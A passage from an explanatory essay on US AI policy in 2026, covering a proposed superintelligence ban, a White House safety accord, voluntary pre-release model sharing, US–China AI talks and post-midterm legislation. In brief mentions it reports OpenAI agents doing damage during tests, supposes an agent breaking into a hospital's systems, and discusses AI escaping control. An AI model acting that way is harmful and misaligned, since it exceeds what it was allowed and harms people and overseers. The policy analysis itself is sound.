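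Johnson's objection applies more strongly to the temporary pause than to the permanent ban. Models far short of superintelligence can already find weaknesses in software and help with military planning, and people can mostly control them. If American companies stopped improving such models for two years while a new department hired staff, Chinese companies could catch up even if superintelligence never arrives. That risk is the best reason for the position some people in the industry described to Casar, which was that they opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

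The sponsors' answer is diplomacy and export controls on technology that other countries would need. Khanna thinks China would accept a treaty with monitoring of frontier laboratories, because a closed society has even more to fear from AI that escapes control. His argument is plausible, but the same fear would also give each country a reason to keep a secret programme in case the other cheats. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres in both countries, and neither government has offered it.

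Mueller's warning about authoritarian control also has more force here than against the European or state laws. The president could dismiss the head of a cabinet department at any time, and so influence which companies may build advanced AI, which systems they must disable and whose assets the government seizes. An administration could use these powers to stop a chatbot from criticising it. Congress could instead set up a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms, but this may offer less protection than it once did, because Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

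Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be much worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". His group had more to lose from a bad law than a sceptic would, because a failed ban could discredit milder rules.

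### The White House accord

Trump uses the same word to mean any AI. In his UN speech he said that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and that American government documents would from then on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September, is therefore best read as an accord on AI in general.

*'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies in the accord as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Large companies already have auditors and board committees for their finances, so the measures are familiar and the companies could adopt them quickly. The weakness is that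 each company can decide what its auditor sees and can leave the accord.

Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes Trump's reasoning on the day of the signing. He said the executives don't want anything to go wrong because "their companies are at stake", and that they would be "policing each other". Johnson also hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and had argued that Congress is less qualified than the people building AI.

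Boeing's history is a good reason for doubt. The company's survival also depended on safe products, and its engineers knew more about its aircraft than any official did. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress could have given the agency enough experts of its own to inspect the flight software, though Johnson is right that members of Congress could not have inspected it themselves.

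The accord may still create one unintended legal risk for its signatories, which companies that signed nothing would not face. If a signatory tells the public that an outside auditor checks its safety controls and then denies the auditor access to them, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, is also voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a process for frontier developers to share models with the government before public release. This gives officials time to warn banks or power companies about a new hacking ability. It helps less against a model that does damage during tests, as OpenAI's agents did a month after the order. A president can also revoke the order without Congress's approval.

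### Two names for one dialogue

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in the same week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. The two governments agreed to talk about AI risks, which Khanna called a useful step. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* that China, in a statement the next day, called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term, but according to the American account, both sides had agreed to it.

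Given what Trump means by "superintelligence", the Chinese name is a fair translation, so the different names don't show a disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming. They also need not delay the incident channel. If an agent from an American company breaks into a hospital in Shanghai, officials can discuss the time, the affected computers and the company's name without agreeing on what kind of intelligence was responsible.

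The treaty that Sanders and Khanna want would need much more precise language. "Superintelligence" could mean different things in the English and Chinese texts, and the American president who signed the treaty might use the word for nearly all AI. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting computing operations and chips, which mean the same thing in both languages. Nuclear treaty negotiators likewise spent much of their effort defining a launcher and deciding how inspectors would count launchers.

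### Congress after the midterms

The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Bills that have not passed lapse when Congress ends its term on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again. They had said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won the midterm elections.

Democrats won the November 2026 midterms by a wide margin. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The result makes some AI law more likely, but it only slightly improves the chances of a ban. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four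 Republican votes. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind, a permanent ban is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

Democrats have not agreed on who would write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties. One of its leaders, Moran, co-sponsored the kill switch bill, which legislators can support without agreeing about superintelligence.

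AI self-improvement is most likely to enter federal law through the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. They have also worked on a broader draft whose frontier provisions rely on terms such as frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now revising the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

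A company unsure whether its use of AI counts as self-improvement could file a report. These reports would show officials how much of the work AI was doing at each company. Khanna would need to know this before he could set a threshold for his ban.

Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which would make Republican votes in the Senate harder to win. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so the next laws on frontier AI may again come from the states.
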